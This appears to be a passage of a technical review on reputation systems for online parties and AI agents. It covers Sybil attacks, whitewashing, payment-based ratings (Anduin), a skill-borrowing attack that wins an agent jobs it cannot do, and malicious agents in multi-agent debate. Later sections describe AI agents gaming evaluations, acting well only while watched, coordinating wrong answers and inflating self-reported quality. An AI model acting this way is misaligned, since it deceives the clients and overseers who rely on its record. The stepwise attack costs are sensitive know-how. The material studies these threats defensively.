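*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It scores a model's answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers, without comparing it to a correct answer. Training on this score restored most of the truthfulness that an eight-billion-parameter model had lost in earlier training, even when a much smaller model computed the score. However, the models were answering questions, not rating agents they had dealt with. The method also still rewards agreement,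 so raters built on the same model could earn high scores by making the same mistakes.

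## Can a system withstand fake identities?

Averages, majority filters and peer prediction all treat each rater as a separate party. In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities and rates through all of them. Instead of recruiting ten other raters to lie, an attacker can open ten accounts, with no accomplices to pay and no risk that one will defect.

### Checking that identities are distinct

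The obvious defence is to verify that each identity belongs to a different party. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) considers whether the members of a network can do this without a central authority when they know each other only through messages. They have two methods.

One defence is to require every identity to complete a task that takes an ordinary computer's full capacity, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. An attacker with ten times the ordinary computing power can still pass as ten parties. The members must also send out all the puzzles at the same moment, because otherwise one computer can solve them in turn under different names.

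The other method is to accept any identity that enough existing members vouch for. If three are enough, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are possible unless all parties have about the same resources and coordinate their checks, assumptions he calls extreme and unrealistic. Equal resources are even harder to assume now that anyone can rent computers by the hour. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* infers from Douceur's result that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely. It adds that the authority must make sure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so. A government can try to do this for people, but an authority that certifies programs has to identify their owners, because one owner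 can run any number of copies of a program.

### What free names cost honest newcomers

An attacker can also use its identities one after another, which is called whitewashing. An agent gains by returning under a new name whenever its score has fallen below a newcomer's. A system can remove this gain by treating newcomers as badly as known cheats. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this treatment harms the community as a whole.

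In their model, players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each period, newcomers replace a share *α* of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but changing names is free.

If players had to keep their names, they could cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period. If players can change their names, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 and return under a new name, and others will cooperate with it as they would with any newcomer. In theory, the players could prevent this without mistreating newcomers by agreeing that one act of cheating ends all cooperation forever. But then one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

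The workable alternative is for newcomers to pay dues. A newcomer always cooperates with an established player, who cheats it with probability *q*. In a large population with very few mistakes, the dues have these effects:

- A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − *α*, and then loses 2*q* on average, because being cheated turns a payoff of 1 into −1.
- An established player meets a newcomer with probability *α*, and then gains *q* on average.
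- An established name is therefore worth 2*q*(1 − *α*) + *qα* = *q*(2 − *α*) more per period than a new one.

Cheating another established player brings an extra 1 today. The cheat then has to start again next period, if it hasn't left by then, so cheating doesn't pay when:

(1 − *α*) · *q* · (2 − *α*) ≥ 1

If 10% of players leave each period, *q* must be at least 0.585. An honest newcomer then loses about 1.05 in its first period. Established players collect half of that, and the other half benefits nobody. The community earns 5.3% less than it would with full cooperation. If 25% leave each period, the community's loss rises to 14%, because more of the players are newcomers at any time.

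Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better than dues when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. Having newcomers start with small deals is less efficient, because the value newcomers give up goes to nobody. The proof assumes that the public history is accurate. False ratings would reduce efficiency further.

An entry fee can replace the dues without waste, because another party receives the money. But the right amount is hard to set. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, 10% of players leave each period, and a fee matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. The fee must exceed 100 to outweigh a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player expects to earn only 10 over its whole stay, so it never joins.

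"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favours *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary gives each person exactly one pseudonym for each community, and members distrust anyone without one. A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a pseudonym without seeing it. The scheme restores almost full cooperation and protects privacy, but it still needs an authority that can recognise a person who applies twice.

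### Why no symmetric rule is Sybilproof

If a system can't keep fake identities out, its scoring rule might still make them useless. Many scoring rules are *symmetric*, meaning that a party's score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the parties are. eBay's subtraction is symmetric, and so is a beta score that pools everyone's ratings. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule is Sybilproof. The proof needs only a few steps:

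1. Take any network in which the rule ranks a party A above a party B. Such a network must exist unless the rule always gives everyone the same score, which would make it useless.
2. B creates one new identity for every party in the network, including a copy of A called A′.
3. B makes the copies rate each other exactly as the originals rate each other. The original ratings stay as they were, and no ratings connect the originals with the copies.
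4. The network now has two identical halves. If every party swapped names with its copy, the pattern of ratings would be the same as before. A symmetric rule must therefore give A and A′ equal scores.
5. B owns A′. B ranked below A before the attack, and now has an identity level with A.

B can carry out the attack without deceiving any honest party or knowing how the rule works, as long as it can freely create new identities and ratings between them. The proof shows only that B can tie with A, but B can repeat the copying. After nine copies, ten identities share A's score and B owns nine of them, so a relying party that picks among them at random chooses one of B's 90% of the time.

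The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem. Even if an attacker can add only one extra identity, rather than a copy of the whole network, no symmetric rule can always prevent it from improving its rank.

A rule can be exempt from the theorem only if it treats some parties differently from the start. EigenTrust does this with its pre-trusted peers, but it still isn't Sybilproof, because one party with two identities can raise its share by passing trust back and forth between them, just as two colluders can.

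### Scores measured from the relying party's position

A relying party knows that it is not a fake itself, so it can count only the trust that reaches an agent through a chain of ratings starting with its own. One such rule uses *maximum flow*. It treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most water that could flow to it from the relying party through the whole network.

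An attacker can connect its own identities with pipes of any size, but water reaches them only through pipes from other parties. Splitting into many identities only divides that incoming capacity, so none of them can receive more flow than the attacker did under one name. Loiseau calls a rule with this property *value-Sybilproof*.

The attacker may still be able to improve its rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose a relying party trusts V with 3 units and W with 2, and V trusts W with 2. V's score is 3. W's is 4, because 2 units arrive directly and 2 through V. V then creates a second identity, which nobody trusts, and rates W from that identity instead of its own. The 2 units that reached W through V no longer do, so W's score drops to 2 and V, still at 3, ranks first.

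The protection a relying party needs against fake identities depends on how it chooses agents. If it deals with any agent scoring at least 3, it needs scores that fake identities can't manipulate. Maximum flow doesn't protect the ranking from fake identities, so it isn't enough for a party that always picks the top-ranked agent.

PathRank, another rule in Loiseau's slides, protects both. It scores each agent by the single strongest path from the relying party, and every added link makes a path weaker. V can lower W's score only if W's strongest path runs through V, but in that case V already ranks above W and gains nothing by cutting the path. But PathRank ignores every path except the strongest. An agent whom 50 trusted raters recommend can score no better than one with a single equally strong recommendation, and one mistaken rater is enough to raise an agent's score.

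Other designs accept that an attacker can gain something from fake identities. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims to limit that gain.

### Limiting each rater's influence

Flow rules restrict whose ratings reach the relying party. The *influence limiter*, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed in 2007, accepts ratings from anyone but gives new raters almost no weight. It is meant for systems in which a relying party gets a prediction, tries the item and then reports how it turned out.

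Each rater has an influence that starts near zero. Raters report one after another, and each report moves the current estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = (1 − *β*) · old estimate + *β* · report

Here *β* is the rater's influence, or 1 if the influence is larger than that. When the relying party reports the true outcome, as 1 for good or 0 for bad, the rater's influence changes:

change in influence = *β* · (squared error of old estimate − squared error of report)

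Suppose the estimate is 0.5 and a new rater with an influence of 0.01 reports 0.9. The estimate rises only to 0.504. If the outcome is good, the squared error is 0.25 for the original estimate and 0.01 for the rater's report, and the rater gains 0.0024 of influence. If the outcome is bad, the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.81, and the rater loses 0.0056. A rater that repeats the existing estimate gains no influence, so copies of a good rater don't build up influence by agreeing with it.

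With these formulas, a rater that makes a prediction worse always loses at least as much influence as the harm it does, measured in squared error. Its influence can't fall below zero, so in total it can't do more harm than the good it has done plus the influence it started with. An attacker with 1,000 fake identities, each starting at 0.01, can do at most 10 units of net harm. If each starts at 0.0001, the limit is 0.1.

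This protection also limits the influence of honest raters at first. In the example above, a rater that reported 0.9 every time, and was right every time, would need 22 reports to rise from 0.01 to full influence, or 43 if it started from 0.0001. Until then, the system discards most of the rater's information. In a 2008 follow-up, Resnick and Sami proved that any system with this kind of guarantee must discard useful information from every honest rater, and that the amount grows at least logarithmically with the number of fake identities the system has to withstand. Like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, this loss falls on honest newcomers because nobody can distinguish them from fakes.

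The guarantee also has a gap, because it adds up prediction errors without regard to what they cost the relying party. A rater could gain influence by rating one-cent purchases accurately, then use it to mislead the relying party about a large one. A designer could weight the errors by purchase price, but only if the price is known in advance.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes another protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. The total damage still depends on how many users an attacker can register. The influence limiter addresses this by lowering the starting influence as the expected number of fakes rises.

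### Anduin

Flow rules need ratings, but software that buys services rarely writes reviews. It does leave payment records, which *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns into scores. Circle's research arm produced the paper. The company issues USDC, a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar, so it has a commercial interest in markets that use such payments.

The records come from *x402*, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service without a checkout page. When the program requests a paid resource, the server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary submits the payment to a blockchain. Most payments are in USDC. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, Ramji and colleagues counted 66.1 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments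 totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin treats each payment as a sign of trust. It draws a network with buyers on one side and providers on the other, and links each buyer to the providers it paid in the past 90 days. The rating of a new provider depends on routes with three links:

1. The buyer has paid a *known provider*.
2. Another buyer, the *co-user*, has paid the same known provider.
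3. The co-user has also paid the new provider.

In the paper's example, a buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to the new one, and a second co-user has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues calculate three ratings for the new provider:

- The *flow rating* is the maximum flow from the buyer to the new provider. The co-users could carry 9 between them, but only 4 can leave the buyer, so the rating is 4.
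- The *summation rating* gives each co-user its own copy of the buyer's $4. The first can carry 4 and the second 1, so the rating is 5.
- The *amplified rating* also makes one copy per co-user, but the co-users share the total of 8. The first can carry all of it, so the rating is 8.

The flow rating cannot exceed what the buyer itself has spent. This limit makes the rating hard to inflate, but many providers reach it and end up with the same rating. The other two ratings relax the limit so that agreement between several co-users counts for more.

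### What a fake rating costs

An attacker can create any number of buyers and have them pay its own provider. This costs only the transaction fees, because the money stays with the attacker. But to connect these buyers to the target, the attacker must also pay the target's known providers, which it does not control.

Ramji and colleagues prove that none of the three ratings can exceed the total of these outside payments. Every route to the attacker's provider includes a link from a known provider to one of the attacker's fake buyers, and the capacity of that link is the amount the buyer paid. If the attacker spends $100 at the known providers, its own provider's rating can't exceed 100, whether the money comes from one identity or a hundred. Large payments between the attacker's identities don't raise this limit, because they increase the capacity of only the last link in the route.

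The accuracy test compared ratings as of 21 June 2026 with the new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. It covered 813 buyers, who had an average of about 381 providers each to choose from. The cost of an attack was calculated as the least an attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first for all 813 buyers, or in the top 25 for all of them.

Anduin was compared with three simpler rules. *Usage* counts all the buyers that have paid a provider. *Collaborative filtering*, a standard method in shopping recommendations, counts only the co-users that have paid it. *Co-user spending* adds up what those co-users have paid it.

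| Rating | Buyers whose next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-user spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating is almost as accurate as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Random selection would put the right provider first about 0.3% of the time. The flow rating has the strictest limit but predicts poorly, and it gives several providers the same score for 78% of buyers. Ranking by usage looks secure at the top only because one very busy provider is hard to overtake, and this protection has almost disappeared by the top 25.

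The paper's introduction gives the amplified rating's attack cost alongside an accuracy of 23.6%, but the two figures come from different versions of the rating. The cost is for a version that uses dollars and fees, which has an accuracy of 22.8%. The 23.6% is for a version that uses the logarithm of each buyer's payments. The difference in accuracy is tiny, but logarithms make fake identities more useful. With natural logarithms, an honest co-user's $100 counts as about 4.6, while 100 fake buyers that pay $1 each count as about 69 in total.

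The $8,259 is a fifth of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so a fraudster who wanted only their money would have to win a large share of their business to profit. But the same fake payments can influence every buyer that uses a popular provider, and some buyers are worth much more than others. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching the top of its list would cost $291, which might be a small price for an attacker that wanted to feed that buyer false data. The calculation also treats the outside payments as a pure loss, although they buy real services that the attacker may be able to use.

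### Where Anduin's guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. An attacker could become a known provider by first selling something cheap and useful, as EigenTrust's spies earned trust by sharing authentic files. Suppose the buyer in the example has paid $4 to a provider that the attacker owns. The attacker then creates 100 buyers, each of which pays $4 to that provider and $4 to a new one. It can reuse the same few dollars, so the 200 payments cost $3.40 in fees at the paper's average of 1.7 cents each. The new provider's summation and amplified ratings both reach 400. Only the flow rating stays at 4, because the buyer never spent more than $4.

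The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. But x402 buyers pay before they know what they will get, so a provider that returns worthless data has still received a payment from an honest co-user, and its rating rises. Nasrulin and colleagues similarly point out that fake identities can earn real praise from honest users. Many defences assume that attackers find it hard to form links with honest parties, but Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu observe that this assumption seems to fail in real settings.

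A rating that predicts purchases also doesn't necessarily measure quality. Ramji and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the buyer paid the provider, whether or not the buyer got anything useful in return. In their data, 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have needed the service only once, and others may have been dissatisfied, but Anduin counts both as support.

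Repeat purchases would be better evidence. When the researchers counted the different days on which a buyer paid a provider, the accuracy of the amplified rating rose to 25.5%. They left this version out of the cost comparison because they could not put a price on the days an attacker would have to wait.

The 813 test buyers are also an unusual group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and the 813 were those whose first new provider already had at least two buyers. The results therefore provide little evidence about the majority, who made no payments that month, or about providers just starting out.

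In Anduin, a buyer that has never paid anyone sees no ratings because it has no known providers. A new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list of providers. Somebody has to choose the providers on that list, so a buyer's first choices still depend on the kind of central authority that the rest of the design avoids.

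## Does an AI agent's record predict what it will do next?

Payment records like the ones Anduin uses can be expensive to fake, but they only describe the past. They help a relying party choose an agent only if the agent keeps behaving as it did while it earned the record, as the beta score assumes. The operator of an agent built on an LLM can replace any part of it, including its model, instructions (the prompt), tools and memory, without changing the agent's name. So the assumption may not be safer for software than for people, even though a program doesn't get tired or take a dislike to a customer.

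### A new model under an old name

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a typical history in which a personal agent starts in a chat application, moves from a laptop to a server, switches to a different model and finishes a task in other software. Its user still treats it as the same agent, but a relying party that looks up its score may see ratings earned with a model the agent no longer uses.

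Suppose an agent has succeeded in 95 of 100 dealings, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 60% of the time. Without forgetting, the beta score starts at 0.94 and takes another 72 dealings on average, about 29 of them failures, to fall to 0.8. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score starts at about 0.875 and drops below 0.8 after three dealings on average.

Outsiders can change an agent too. The survey *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a compromised tool can feed an agent false prices or carry out a different transaction from the one it requested. An attacker can also plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory, which bias its decisions in later sessions and may change its behaviour too gradually for anyone to notice. The agent's wallet address and cryptographic signature stay the same throughout, and the survey points out that neither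 shows what an agent can do or which policies it follows.

A reputation system could start a new record whenever the model changes. Honest operators would then lose a good record each time they upgraded, which would give them a reason to delay upgrades or hide them. The rule would also permit whitewashing, because an operator could erase a bad record by announcing a new model. A compromise is to keep part of the old evidence. If the system kept a tenth of the record in the example, the agent would have 9.5 good outcomes and 0.5 bad ones. Its score would be 0.875, and its uncertainty would rise from 0.02 to 0.17.

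How much of an agent's record should carry over to a new version depends on how closely that version behaves like the old one. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure this separately from performance. A more capable model could still break a rule that the old one kept. The test first runs the same agent twice on the same model to measure how much its behaviour normally varies, then compares its behaviour across two models. It also checks for cases where an agent says it will follow a policy but violates it under pressure. A separate model judges the outputs, so the result depends on that judge.

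Researchers have not agreed on what has to stay the same for an agent to count as the same agent. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) measures identifiability, continuity, consistency, persistence and recovery. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) adds the question of who has the authority to change an agent's stable properties. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* asks whether two processes with the same copied memory are both the original. Designers of reputation systems need to answer that last question, because if every copy inherits the score, an operator can use one good record to vouch for any number of agents.

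Even an agent whose parts never change may behave well only while doing so benefits it, as in an on-off attack, or while someone is evaluating it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, warn that agents can optimise for the evaluation procedure and pass standard tests without real competence.

### A separate record for each skill

A record can also mislead when it comes from a different kind of work. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts reviewed the audits. A client needs an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. If a system pools all the tasks, the first agent has a beta score of 0.92 and the second 0.86, so the first agent wins the job even though all 500 of its tasks were debugging.

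Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. The card would record the agent's success rate, how recent the evidence is and how thoroughly each result was checked, so an expert review would count for more than an automated scan. For the audit, the system would ignore both agents' debugging records. They have not tested this design.

Keeping a separate record for each skill divides the evidence. An agent with 100 dealings spread evenly over 20 skills has only five in each. It also starts with no record whenever it tries a new kind of task, however well it has done elsewhere.

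### Borrowing evidence from related skills

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a compromise between one overall score and fully separate ones. They count each attempt at a task as an *episode*, which a program marks between 0 and 1. An agent's estimate for a skill is a weighted average of its results:

estimate = Σ (weight · episodes · average mark) / Σ (weight · episodes)

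The sums run over all skills. The skill in question has a weight of 1, related skills have a smaller weight *β*, and unrelated skills have a weight of 0. Suppose an agent has two episodes with the bill-splitting app Splitwise, averaging 0.5, and 20 with the payment app Venmo, averaging 0.9. With *β* = 0.1, its estimate for Splitwise is:

(2 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 20 · 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 · 20) = 2.8 / 4 = 0.7

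Setting *β* to 0 excludes the Venmo episodes and gives 0.5. Giving every skill a weight of 1 produces a single overall score of 0.86.

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents and four skills in two related groups to find out when borrowing helps. A router sent each task to the agent with the highest estimate. They measured *routing regret*, the difference in true competence between the best agent for the task and the agent the router chose. When agents differed a lot and had only one episode per skill, average regret was 0.176 with separate records and 0.107 with borrowing.

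The advantage disappeared as evidence grew, because a long record in one skill made evidence from other skills unnecessary. A single overall score was good enough when agents were much alike. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing evidence at a fixed weight made the choices slightly worse. Xia and Wang avoid this with an adaptive version, which multiplies the weight *β* by the measured correlation between two skills and ignores negative correlations. A small weight was enough. In one set of runs, regret fell from 0.160 to 0.109 as *β* rose to 0.1, and larger weights helped little more.

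They then looked for the same conditions in AppWorld, a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the results. They analysed published results for 14 agents on the same 168 tasks. Each agent combined one of four models from 2023 and 2024 with one of four ways of organising its work. The best single agent averaged 0.743. Using the best agent for each app raised the average to 0.784, and using the best for each task would have raised it to 0.933.

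This comparison is biased toward separate scores, because the best agent for each app was chosen using the same results that were then averaged. Choosing this way can never do worse than using one agent for everything, and luck alone would produce some gain. Luck has more influence when there are fewer episodes, and the gains fit that pattern: 0.059 to 0.089 in subsets with 9 to 12 episodes per agent and skill, 0.041 with 24, and 0.010 in a harder set with 47.5. Xia and Wang attribute the differences to how strongly the skills correlate, which also roughly fits the numbers. The AppWorld results don't show whether borrowing evidence improved the choices, since the comparison used no borrowed evidence. With 24 episodes per skill, Xia and Wang expect little benefit from borrowing.

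### How one easy success wins a different job

An attacker can exploit borrowing without a single false rating. Suppose its agent has completed *B* episodes of an easy skill with perfect marks and has never attempted the target skill. The only evidence for the target skill is then borrowed evidence, and the weight appears in both halves of the fraction:

estimate = (*β* · *B* · 1) / (*β* · *B*) = 1

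Both *β* and *B* cancel, so one perfect episode, however small its weight, gives the agent a perfect estimate in a skill it doesn't have. It would rank above an honest agent with 24 episodes in the target skill and an average mark of 0.93.

Xia and Wang tested the attack on the AppWorld records, with a note-taking app as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. Regret on phone tasks rose from 0 to 0.94 because the router sent them all to an agent that couldn't do them. Splitting the easy episodes across as many as six identities or starting again under a new name worked equally well. The attack failed when the agent had some real failures at phone tasks on its record, because those failures counted at full weight. Xia and Wang say the attack works from *β* = 0.05, but their algebra implies that any weight above zero is enough, so 0.05 may be the smallest positive value they tried.

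Proof that the dealings took place doesn't help here, because the attacker's episodes are real and a program has verified them. The router draws the wrong conclusion from them.

Several obvious defences failed. Limiting the number of easy episodes does not help when one is enough for the attack, and reducing the weight does not help because the weight cancels out. The adaptive version borrowed evidence from the easy skill just as readily, because the two skills are correlated among honest agents (0.861). A detector that looked for perfect marks in the easy skill and no attempts at the target skill caught every attacker, but this made no difference unless the system acted on the warning.

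Only one of the tested defences worked. It bars an agent from borrowing evidence for a skill until the agent has at least one episode in it, and it brought regret back to 0. The attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing. That failure stays on its record at full weight, so the attacker then needed 64 easy successes to win phone tasks again. Xia and Wang consider this a heavy burden, but a program may be able to complete 64 easy tasks quickly and cheaply. With two or more failures on record, 64 successes weren't enough, but the attacker has no reason to fail more than once before it attacks. The rule also denies borrowed evidence to honest agents that are new to a skill, which need it most.

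Another possible defence, which Xia and Wang didn't test, is to add the beta score's imaginary good outcome and imaginary bad one to their formula. The weight cancels only because the formula has no starting evidence. With this addition, an attacker with one easy success and *β* = 0.1 would have an estimate of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and would need more than 80 easy successes to pass an honest agent with an estimate of 0.9. This wouldn't stop the attack, but honest newcomers to a skill could still borrow some evidence.

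The regret of 0.94 also assumes a fixed record. If the router updated its records after each task, the score of an attacker with one easy success would fall from 1 to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, after its first failed phone task. The attacker would then have to return under a new name and succeed at another easy task. Updating therefore limits the damage when each task is worth little, but it can't prevent the loss if the attacker only wanted the first phone task.

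All of this applies to tasks that a program can check. Xia and Wang exclude services such as writing and translation, where the evidence is someone's opinion and the router would also have to estimate how reliable the rater is.

### Reputation in a vote among agents

A system can also use reputation to decide how much weight each agent's answer gets, instead of choosing one agent for the job. In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after seeing the others', and combine them into one result. Zhang and colleagues built MiniRep for the last step. It considers each agent's history, but also checks the current answers before the vote:

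1. It scores each answer by how well it agrees with the others, counting agents that run on the same model as one source. A small language model, trained to recognise correct answers, adds its own estimate.
2. A second trained model looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a false claim that the agents already agree.
3. MiniRep raises or lowers each agent's historical weight according to these checks. It also limits the combined weight of agents that share a model, so that three equally weighted copies together get 1.11 times the weight of one.
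4. It selects seven of the ten agents, combines their answers by weight, and updates their records for the next task.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues made three of the ten agents malicious and tested seven kinds of attack. In three of these attacks, the malicious agents coordinated on a wrong answer: one picked at random, one chosen to do the most damage, or one they supported with different-looking responses. In two others, they answered honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked, either all together or a few at a time. In the last two, they made a small change to an honest answer, such as swapping an arithmetic operation or altering a boundary value.

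The tasks came from three datasets. MATH contains competition mathematics, HumanEval Pro contains Python programming problems, and GoEmotions contains short texts to be labeled with the emotions they express. The researchers varied which models the agents used and which agents were malicious, which gave 112 combinations for each dataset.

They compared MiniRep with seven other methods. Two used no history and gave agents equal votes, one to all ten agents and the other to seven chosen at random. One kept a running average of each agent's past quality. The other four were the beta score, EigenTrust, TrueSkill (a rating system for online games) and a scoring formula from the Babylon software project. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of the main methods got right.

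| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, no attack | HumanEval Pro, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting, all ten | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 |
| Running average | 54.75 | 53.85 | 77.50 | 74.69 |
| Beta score | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 | 42.01 | 76.50 | 77.92 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 77.75 | 78.15 |

MiniRep scored highest on MATH under attack, with 61.95% compared with 54.37% for the beta score, the next best method. On HumanEval Pro under attack, it led EigenTrust by only 0.23 points. On GoEmotions under attack, MiniRep found the exact set of emotions more often than any other method, but the beta score did better when partly correct answers earned credit.

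Without attackers, equal voting beat every other baseline on MATH and beat all the methods, including MiniRep, on HumanEval Pro. Like discounting raters, giving some votes less weight can waste useful answers when every agent is honest, but it helps when some are malicious. Attacks lowered the MATH result by 15.5 points with equal voting and by only 0.88 points with the beta score.

MiniRep lost 4.8 points on MATH when attackers were added, more than the beta score did. It still led the beta score by 7.6 points, mainly because it was better at choosing correct answers even without attackers, when it led by 11.5 points. It had no such advantage when all ten agents used weaker models, scoring 35.71% under attack compared with 36.04% for the beta score.

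EigenTrust did well on programming but gave little protection on mathematics. At least one malicious answer got into its pool on 95% of attacked MATH tasks, about as often as with seven agents chosen at random. This is likely because its formula subtracts negative feedback from positive and gives zero trust to any agent with more negative than positive. If every agent has zero trust, the version tested here treats them all alike. When there was no attack, the small checking model rated 45% of answers as poor on MATH, compared with 6% on HumanEval Pro, so many honest agents may have ended up with zero trust on MATH.

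The two attacks that began with honest answers were also easier to resist than they might have been. In one, all three attackers submitted bad answers on every task after the thirtieth, and each bad answer gave the system more evidence against them. An attacker that waited for one valuable task before answering badly would hardly change the average accuracy, however much harm that answer did.

### Does classical reputation transfer to debate?

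Zhang and colleagues argue that classical reputation methods don't transfer to multi-agent debate, for two reasons. An eBay buyer rates a sale after seeing what arrived, but a debate produces one combined answer, so nobody observes how much each agent contributed to it. Classical methods also assume that bad behaviour eventually leads to visibly bad outcomes, but a group of malicious agents can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

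The experiments support only part of this argument. MiniRep receives each agent's answer separately, so the contributions are visible, but it still needs a reliable judgement of whether each answer is right. Zhang and colleagues supplied that judgement with their small checking model, and gave the same feedback to every method that kept a history. With this feedback, the beta score, unchanged since 2002, lost less than one point to attacks on MATH. The score worked in the new setting once it had feedback to count, but that feedback had to come from a separate source.

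Their argument is more convincing for debates in which agents influence one another. If a malicious agent persuades three honest ones to change their answers, a system that scores only final answers will lower the reputation of all four, and the persuader will look no worse than the agents it misled. The experiments don't test this, because they included no rounds of discussion. The researchers generated the answers in advance and replayed the same ones for every method, which made the comparison fairer.

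It is also unclear how much reputation contributes to MiniRep's results. MiniRep used the checking model before each vote, while the other methods received its output only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without the checks. Comparing it with equal voting that used the same checks could also show whether the agents' histories added anything. There is some evidence that the checking models had not just memorised the attacks. The researchers trained them on five of the seven attacks, and MiniRep's MATH accuracy on the other two was 61.0% and 62.4%, about the same as on the first five.

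MiniRep's detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers on MATH and about 10% on HumanEval Pro. It could flag at most 30% of agents on any task, which matches the share of malicious agents in the experiments. The operator of a real network wouldn't know that share.

The researchers used only 100 tasks per dataset, the same ones in all 112 conditions, and gave no margins of error. A method with a true accuracy of 60% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 70% on 100 tasks. Differences between methods are more reliable than the individual scores because every method handled the same tasks, but the 0.23-point lead on HumanEval Pro is too small to mean much.

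MiniRep also needs a correct list of which agents share a model, and it assumes that each agent keeps its identity from task to task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a managed registry could supply the list. If an operator could register three copies of one model as three different models, the limit on their combined weight would not apply. The list would also need updating every time an operator changed an agent's model but kept its name.

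## What happens when AI agents assess themselves or each other?

A *self-assessment* is a claim about an agent's quality that comes from the agent or its operator. Whoever receives it has to take it on trust, as a registry does when it asks operators which model each agent runs on. An agent may state how good it is before it gets a job or grade its own work afterwards, and agents also grade each other. These cases differ in who gains from a false report and who could notice it.

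### An agent states its own quality

An agent that overrates itself benefits its operator by bringing in work. The client can detect the exaggeration only after the job, and only if it can tell good work from bad. References that an agent selects from past partners at least describe real dealings, but an agent can give itself any score without having done any work.

Suppose a router always picks the agent with the highest claim:

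| Agent | True quality | Claimed quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The router picks E every time and gets a quality of 0.40, while choosing at random would give 0.66 on average. On a scale that ends at 1, A could exaggerate its quality by at most 0.10, but E has exaggerated by 0.55. Once an agent claims more than all the honest ones, its true quality no longer affects the choice, and the job goes to whichever agent claims the most. That need not be the worst agent, since D would win by claiming 0.96. But poor agents have the most to gain from lying, because they would get no work otherwise.

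In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest in the pool. A router assigned 100 tasks with each of three methods: choosing an agent at random, choosing the one with the highest claimed quality, and choosing the one with the highest *attested* quality, meaning a score that someone other than the agent vouches for. Prakash then repeated the comparison with real Claude models, whose answers another model graded from 1 to 10.

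| Method | Simulated quality (0–1) | Real models (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest claim | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

In the simulation, the highest claim always belonged to a dishonest agent, so choosing by claims was worse than ignoring them. Prakash calls this the provenance paradox. But across 36 combinations of pool size, dishonest share and exaggeration, choosing by claims did worse than random choice in only 10, mostly where at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and exaggerated by a medium or large amount. The abstract overstates this result by describing the effect as reliable whenever dishonest agents are present.

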